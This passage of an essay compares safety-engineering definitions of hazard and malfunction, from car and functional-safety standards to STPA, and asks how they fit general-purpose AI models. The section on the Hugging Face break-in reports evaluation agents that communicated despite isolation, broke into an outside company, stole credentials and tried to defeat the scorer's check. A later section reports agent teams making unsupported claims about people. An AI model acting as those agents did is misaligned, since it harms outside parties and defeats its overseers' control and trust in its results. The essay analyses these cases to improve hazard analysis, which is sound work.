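Nobody has to establish whether a wrong prediction is a malfunction, a specification mistake or a limit of the technology. The maker must show that the two probabilities are right, but evidence gathered before release may not be enough to show this. ISO 21448 presumes that developers will remove unreasonable risk before release. As Koopman and Widen read UL 4600, developers may expect to have removed it but still be considerably uncertain that they have.

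The standard therefore requires safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. For the claim about prediction, the indicator could be the share of turns in which a pedestrian crossed after the software had predicted that they would not. The car can measure this itself by comparing the predicted path with the one the pedestrian took.

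Suppose the fleet makes 200,000 such turns a month. The claim allows 20 wrong predictions, but the cars record 60. If emergency braking works as well as the maker claimed, the expected number of collisions is now

60 × 0.001 = 0.06 per month

or one in about 17 months, when the safety case promised one in 50. A maker who only counted collisions would have roughly an even chance of recording none in the first year.

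Ratiu and colleagues call the count of wrong predictions a leading indicator, because it can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. A count of collisions is a lagging indicator, and UL 4600 does not let makers rely on lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what later happened. For instance, if two collisions followed the 60 wrong predictions, the figure of one in 1,000 for the emergency braking would probably be wrong too.

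The maker then has to find the cause and respond. Ratiu and colleagues suggest restrictions that depend on how much the risk has risen, from lowering speeds to keeping the cars out of certain places or, in an extreme case, taking the whole fleet off the road. The maker also has to correct the safety case and may retrain the software.

This indicator works only because the car tracked the pedestrian. If the software had never detected the person, it would have had no prediction to compare with the crossing and would have recorded nothing. Ratiu and colleagues point out more generally that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. They add that a safety case is too large for every claim to have an indicator, and that a warning may come too late to act on. They propose a second layer of indicators to monitor the first. One of these would record any loss that occurred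 without a warning from the first layer, which would reveal a gap in the monitoring, but only after the loss.

### Who decides what "safe" means

The definitions of "safe" and "safety case" depend on each other. An item is safe if its risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, and the safety case is an argument that the item is safe. Koopman and Widen say the creator of the safety case is responsible for deciding what "safe" might mean. A company could count a delayed ambulance as a loss and limit how often its robotaxis may cause one, or it could define safety by the number of crashes and treat the delay as a traffic problem.

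This criticism is somewhat more credible because Koopman was a principal contributor to the standard. But Koopman and Widen also point to its long lists of prompts, meant to make developers consider unusual conditions. A company can still adopt a narrow definition, but it has to do so in writing, after going through topics that other people chose.

The standard also requires an independent assessor. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), an unofficial guide, explains that the assessor can be an employee of the developer and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts on the development team do the detailed technical assessment. The assessor's report states how far the developer has met the standard's requirements but does not reveal the contents of the safety case.

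These checks are better at catching omissions than low standards. An assessor can easily see that a safety case has no section on maintenance. An assessor who mainly audits completeness will find it harder to reject a threshold that is too lenient, especially if they work for the company that set it. Outsiders who might object, such as a city's fire department, may never read the argument.

The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* quotes UL describing a safety case as "just one of many important parts" of a complete framework, which also includes other standards and regulators' tests. UL 4600 leaves the level of safety to the company writing the safety case, but a regulator could set that level instead.

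### Safety cases in regulation

Regulators have begun to use safety cases. In 2022 the European Union introduced rules that require manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to its occupants and other road users. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

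The UN rules come in two forms. One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries in that agreement, including the United States, are expected to start putting some or all of the regulation into national law. The other is draft UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize each other's vehicle approvals.

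Regulation No. 185 was not in force in early December 2026 and should take effect at the end of January 2027. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the members six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News, by contrast, expected the new framework to take effect in roughly a month.

Under both sets of rules, manufacturers need an audited safety management system, a safety case and a way to monitor vehicles after release. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Unlike UL 4600, the rules set an outside benchmark by requiring the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

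Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supported much of the draft but said the benchmark was not enough without objective criteria for measuring it. It also warned that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" unless an independent party evaluated it. This is a particular risk in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly investigates after the vehicles are on the road.

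The UN rules cover dangers that arise without a malfunction. Consumer Reports says the draft covers normal driving and critical situations as well as failures. It also requires appropriate reactions to emergency vehicles and forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, so a robotaxi that stopped as designed and blocked a fire engine could break the rules. But the benchmark concerns foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, so it is narrower than the idea of loss in UL 4600. The passenger's neck injury would probably not count against the car that braked for the child, since a careful driver would have braked too.

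ISO's document on the safety of automated driving systems, ISO/TS 5083, followed an earlier technical report, ISO/TR 4804. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the earlier report as supporting guidance on design and testing, and UL 4600 for the overarching safety case. In 2024, while ISO/TS 5083 was still in development, Koopman and Widen wrote that the forthcoming car standards they knew of planned to adopt terms from ISO 26262 and possibly ISO 21448. If ISO/TS 5083 did so, it still defines hazards by malfunctioning or hazardous behaviour. A company that used it to gather evidence for a UL 4600 safety case would then have to look separately for losses those definitions leave out, such as damage to property.

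## Do these definitions fit an AI model that performs capably?

The definitions fit an AI model fairly well if it has one job inside a machine, such as finding pedestrians in camera images, but they fit a general-purpose model badly because nobody has specified a single function it could depart from. Standards for machine learning have so far dealt with models inside machines. They add new causes of dangerous behaviour but leave the idea of a hazard largely unchanged.

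### What the machine learning standards changed

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, TR 5469, on using AI in and around safety functions. It uses IEC 61508's definitions of harm, hazard and systematic failure, so a hazard is still a potential source of harm, whatever the cause. According to ISO/IEC, functions that use machine learning differ in how they are developed. They are "less specification-driven" and depend more on data.

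A programmer who writes an interlock for a rotating blade can state the rule that the power cuts off when the cover rises by 5 millimetres. Developers of a pedestrian detector collect thousands of labelled images instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like. ISO/IEC lists this lack of a prior specification first among the problems of verifying and validating such functions. The images become part of the specification, so if they include nobody in a wheelchair, the effect is much like leaving wheelchair users out of a written requirement.

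More data can also make a model worse. ISO/IEC warns that extra examples of common cases can bias it against rare but real ones. If a model keeps learning in use, its behaviour gradually diverges from what its testers examined.

The technical report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. The second case fits the IEC 61508 model best. If a trained program moves a robot arm and a light curtain stops the arm whenever someone comes near, the engineers don't have to explain how the program chooses its movements. They only have to know where the arm could hurt someone and show that the curtain will stop it in time.

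For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by systematic errors or random hardware errors, much as ISO 26262 does. It also covers undesired behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies" of an AI element, an idea from ISO 21448. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of training data that omit a type of animal, so the model misses that animal on the road. The animal's presence is the triggering condition, and the gap in the data reveals an insufficiency of specification.

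A danger still falls within the document's scope only if the AI element has some shortcoming. If the model correctly detects a child and the car brakes but is hit from behind, the model's output was sufficient. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publishing it.

### Three classes of AI software

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 sorts AI software into three "software technology classes" and treats each differently. The scope clause of IEC's draft Part 1 sets out the treatment:

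| Class | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| I | The standard applies as it stands |
| II | The standard applies together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | The scope clause does not admit the software, though a note allows safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs it |

ISO/IEC's technical report uses a similar scheme to classify AI technologies by how far they could comply with existing functional safety standards. The classes therefore depend on what evidence engineers can produce, not on how capable or dangerous the software is. ISO/IEC considers the evidence strong when a model is based on a known scientific relationship, as is probably the case for a program that predicts a tank's temperature from its heater current. The evidence is much weaker when no theory explains why the model's inputs lead to its outputs, as is usually the case with large language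 models.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for much the same three arrangements as the technical report, and engineers are meant to use it alongside a functional safety standard. The examples in Part 3 were still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. Engineers could therefore have a new IEC 61508 that allows class II software before the examples of how to justify using it are finished.

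Class III software can still create hazards, even though the draft leaves that class out. If a class III model ran a chemical plant, the vessel and its control system would still need a hazard analysis, and conventional safety functions would have to provide the protection. The exclusion only prevents engineers from relying on the model for that protection.

### How many errors a car can tolerate

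A wrong output from a model is often harmless. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima extend the chain of causes in ISO 21448 to identify which errors matter. Their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) deals with sequences of errors. If a detector misses a stopped car in one camera frame, the software can make up for it by braking slightly harder afterwards, but if it misses the car for several seconds, even full braking may come too late.

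Their example is a car that approaches a stationary one at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The specified behaviour is to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short. The car therefore starts braking at a distance of

15² ÷ (2 × 1) + 5 = 117.5 m

The approaching car can brake at up to 8 m/s². While the detector misses the stationary car, the approaching car stops braking and speeds up again at 1 m/s². In one calculation, a 1.9-second interruption in detection doubles the braking the car needs, from 1 to 2 m/s², and a later interruption of 2.1 seconds leads to a collision at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result.

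Czarnecki and Kuwajima work out the worst outcome for any total length of interruption and rate it on the severity scale of ISO 26262:

| Total interruption | Worst collision speed | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | Up to 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | Up to 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | Up to 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | Up to 15 m/s | S3 |

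The worst moment comes late in the approach. With these figures, it is when the car has slowed to about 2.5 metres per second and is 8.2 metres from the stationary car. In the next 1.97 seconds it covers 6.9 metres and speeds up to 4.5 metres per second, which leaves 1.3 metres. At full braking it needs

4.5² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 1.3 m

so the cars just touch. Developers can turn this into a requirement for the detector. If the software updates ten times a second, the whole approach takes up to 150 steps, and the car cannot crash for this reason if braking lapses in fewer than 19 of them.

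Such a requirement works because someone can check whether a car was really there. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that software that predicts or plans has no such ground truth. They would call it a prediction error if the software ruled out a plausible future, such as another car turning. A plan can only be judged as better or worse, or by how close it is to a desired policy. Engineers therefore have a much looser definition of error for prediction and planning than for perception.

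In this method, unlike in HARA, engineers check that the specified behaviour is safe before they study departures from it. The gentle braking passes this check because the car always stops 5 metres short. But the calculation includes only two cars, so it does not cover the risk that a third might run into the back of the first. The hazardous behaviours that Czarnecki and Kuwajima list for this feature are all departures from what the designers intended, such as "unintended hard braking".

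### Models without a single function

The same general-purpose model may check a contract, write a program and suggest a diet. ISO 21448 defines intended functionality as specified functionality, but a developer cannot specify the right answer to every request. This also makes testing hard, because testers need what ISO/IEC call a test oracle, a source of information that determines whether a test has passed. A set of automatic checks is often enough for a short program, but there may be no right answer to check against when someone asks whether to leave a job.

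ISO 21448 describes a performance insufficiency as a "limitation of the technical capability". This wording fits a detector that misses pedestrians. It doesn't cover a general-purpose model that can be dangerous because it is good at something, such as finding weaknesses in software.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation tested whether agents could exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software, and the instructions limited each agent to that weakness. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included targets that could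 not be exploited this way, 30–40% of the total by their estimate.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent much of their effort trying to defeat that check.

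METR relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. It warns that these agents made mistakes, some of which it may not have caught, so the details are less certain than they would be for a smaller incident.

The table classifies the break-in under each definition. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply only to road vehicles, so their rows are analogies.

| Definition | Was there a hazard? | What went wrong? |
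|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Yes, if agents with these skills could damage health, property or the environment. Exposed data alone may not count as harm | The isolation did not work, which is a systematic failure if it was a safety function |
| ISO 26262 | Only if the behaviour could injure someone | Malfunctioning behaviour, since the agents did what their instructions ruled out |
| ISO 21448 | Only if the behaviour could injure someone | Impossible tasks and weak isolation, both arguably insufficiencies of specification |
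| STPA | Yes, if the analysts listed damage to other companies as a loss | OpenAI's control over the agents was inadequate, whether or not anything failed |

METR describes stolen credentials and access to private records but no injury, so this event caused no harm under the two car standards. Whether there was a hazard depends on what else such agents might have accessed. For example, an attack on a hospital's computers could delay treatment.

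Whether the agents' behaviour was a malfunction depends on what their function was. The attack was a misguided attempt to perform that function if it was to get a passing score, but a clear departure from it if it was to solve the task by the permitted route. OpenAI wanted the permitted route and the instructions required it, so the break-in cannot sensibly be read as harm from correct performance.

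Even so, the agents' skill made their disobedience dangerous. Weaker agents with impossible tasks would probably have given up or submitted wrong answers. The agents' disregard for instructions fits poorly under ISO 21448's term "performance insufficiency", which refers to a limit of technical capability, because the agents understood the restrictions on their task but lacked the disposition to obey them.

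IEC 61508 fits this case best if engineers treat the agents as the dangerous equipment and the isolation between them as the protection. The agents communicated through a shared internal service that, as METR understands it, its makers had not explicitly designed to keep users apart. In Zave and Jackson's terms, OpenAI relied on a false assumption about the world, namely that separate agents could not reach each other. Engineers could have tested that assumption without predicting why the agents would communicate.

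### Agents that each serve their own user

Harm can also arise when every agent tries to do what its user asked. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with a team that had a separate agent for each person. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, each with a shared resource that could not satisfy everyone. They ran most scenarios 20 times for each arrangement. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, when the agents in a team could exchange messages.

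| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone (Opus / Sonnet) | One agent per user (Opus / Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Programmers share testing machines before a release | Value of finished changes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic | Patient booked in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

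In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. A single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

Reasonable choices could lead to such results. Suppose two researchers share a budget of 100 units, and each has an urgent job that needs 60. A single agent would finish one job and postpone the other. If two agents each start their own user's job and draw on the budget equally, each job gets 50 units and neither is finished, even though both agents did what their users wanted. In the experiment, spending on unfinished work was strongly associated with the lower scores of larger teams.

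But many of the agents did not perform well even for their own users. As teams sharing a budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, Claude teams made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs. In the clinic, Sonnet 5 agents often offered urgent patients a waiting list or advice instead of an appointment. Instructions that included booking patients the same day and acting on information from relatives raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's. The failures in *Worse Together* therefore involve both individual mistakes and poor coordination, so the paper is not a clear example of good performance causing harm.

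A simpler experiment comes closer. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine could request resource A, request resource B or wait. The group completed all eight jobs only if at least six agents requested A and at least two requested B. All 2,592 responses were valid. In one comparison, the total number of requests for A hardly changed when each agent got its own number instead of one shared by the group or none (158 against 160 out of 216). But the requests were spread differently among the groups, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job. The outcome depended on how the agents' choices combined, so someone who checked each agent separately could easily miss the problem.

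An urgent patient who misses an appointment may be physically harmed, so the clinic contains a hazard under Guide 51. A definition like the one in ISO 26262 is harder to apply. Each user gives their agent a purpose, but Paliskara and colleagues gave the users no shared goal, so the group has no design intent to depart from. The clinic's managers could supply one by stating, for example, that urgent patients come before routine ones. Until they do, engineers could test every agent against its own instructions and find nothing wrong with the group.

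Better performance can make the outcome worse for other people. Researchers at Anthropic simulated an AI consultancy and an AI software team, and found that groups of agents produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent. If a consultancy's specification covers only the client's goals, less ethical advice may meet it better than more ethical advice would. This is closer to harm from correct performance than the break-in is, though unethical advice in a simulation is not an injury under any standard in this family.

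### Starting from capability or use

AI companies and lawmakers often start from what a model can do, or from the damage it has done, rather than from a specified function. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that all the frontier AI companies have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds. A company might decide, for example, that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can substantially help someone build a biological weapon. A model can cross such a threshold by becoming more capable, without malfunctioning.

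European law takes a similar approach. The EU's AI Act of 2024 ties "systemic risk" to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in 2025, singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These include harm from a model that works well, such as when it gives someone competent help with planning a cyberattack.

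Definitions of an incident start with the harm. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain serious harms, including death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The 2024 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is more explicit about causes. It covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, so harm from ordinary use counts even if the system worked. The OECD also defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

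The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, uses "malfunction" in an unusually broad sense. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside bias and unreliable products. Under this scheme, an agent that escapes its operators' control has malfunctioned, even if it pursues its goal skilfully. The Hugging Face agents would fit this category. Systemic risks include the effects on society of many people using AI as intended, such as lost jobs.

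These approaches include many cases that the car standards exclude, but are of limited use to a designer. An incident definition applies only after someone has suffered harm. Capability thresholds apply earlier, but only to the dangers that a company or regulator has selected. A model could fall below every threshold and still give a patient dangerous advice about a common painkiller. Thresholds also don't specify how a capability would lead to harm in a particular product, or which safeguard would stop it.

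### STPA for frontier models

Companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but according to Mylius none describes in any detail a systematic way to find hazards. Mylius proposes to fill this gap with STPA, Leveson's method of looking for unsafe commands and missing controls. Mylius tried the method on a scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The main danger is that the agent leaks confidential code.

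Mylius contrasts STPA with traditional methods, which Mylius says define a hazard as a source of harm that typically arises from component failure. That is roughly right for ISO 26262 but wrong for IEC 61508, whose definition doesn't specify a cause. A more useful feature of STPA is that analysts can turn each hazard into a limit on behaviour. For example, Mylius turns the hazard "the agent transmits sensitive data to external entities" into a rule that the agent must not do so.

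The analysis then covers the people and software around the model. For the decision to shut the agent down, STPA's prompts give four dangers:

- Staff do not shut the agent down when a leak occurs.
- They shut it down when there was no leak.
- They shut it down too late.
- They keep it switched off for longer than necessary.

Two of these are failures to act in time, and two are cases of excessive caution. Excessive caution matters because Mylius counts lost research productivity as a loss.

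The losses in the example are all the company's own, such as stolen intellectual property, fines and damage to its reputation. An attack on another company would count only through its effects on the first company, for instance if the victim might sue. Mylius says a full analysis could include other stakeholders. If OpenAI had used a list like this one, Hugging Face's losses would have counted in their own right only if somebody had thought to add them.

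The evidence that STPA works for frontier models is still thin. Mylius demonstrates the method on paper and does not compare it with what companies do now. Mylius also reports a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but the study concerned the reliability of the service, not the behaviour of a model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA into a guideline for AI called PHASE, which accounts for opaque models, uncertain capabilities and a wide range of possible harms. The researchers found that PHASE helped assessors detect potential sources of harm in both development and operation.

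### Two ways to repair the definitions

One option is to keep malfunction in the definition of hazard and write limits on behaviour into the specification. If the specification says that an agent must not enter other people's computers, doing so is a malfunction, however skilful the break-in. Engineers could keep using the methods they know to test each limit, monitor it in use and trace a breach to its cause. A written limit also makes it harder for a company to argue afterwards that its product worked as designed.

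Limits work best when something enforces them. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings with software that stopped an agent from completing an order until it had read its messages. The Opus 5 teams honoured the special request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns with no changes. Rules against overriding other agents and ordering too early improved the Claude teams' results, but agents still overrode each other. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation also had a clear written limit and ignored it.

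The main objection is that nobody can write all the limits for a model with countless uses. A general rule such as "do not cause harm" would make every injury a breach, so "malfunction" would mean no more than "harm". Specific rules avoid this problem, and developers can add to them as they learn, but someone has to recognize that a behaviour is dangerous before writing a rule against it. A definition of hazard that begins with breaches gives engineers no reason to look for dangers that no rule yet covers.

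The other option is to remove the cause from the definition, as Guide 51, ISO 14971 and UL 4600 do. Engineers would then have to consider harm from a capable model's correct answers as well as its mistakes, and from the combined effects of many agents as well as the behaviour of each. They would not have to settle what the model's function was before considering whom it might hurt.

A fair objection is that this makes almost everything a hazard. A model that can explain chemistry is a potential source of harm, and so is one that can translate the explanation. If a general-purpose model had 1,000 uses, 50 types of user and 20 types of harm, there would be a million combinations, compared with 21,000 scenarios for the roadworks vehicle. The real numbers have no fixed limit. ISO 14971 keeps its broad definition manageable by tying the analysis to a stated intended use, which a general-purpose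 model lacks.

Developers can reduce the work by starting from a short list of severe losses, as they do with STPA and, in effect, with capability thresholds. They will miss some lesser harms, and they may choose a list that suits them. These are serious drawbacks, but outsiders can see the list and argue for additions. Outsiders may have no such list to challenge if the definition itself excludes harm from correct performance.

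The two options also work well together if the broad definition comes first. Engineers can use it to find dangers and then write limits against the worst ones, as Mylius does by turning hazards into rules. In OpenAI's evaluation, the written limit concerned which weakness an agent could exploit. Someone who first asked what thousands of skilled agents might damage would also have had reason to test whether the isolation could withstand agents working together.
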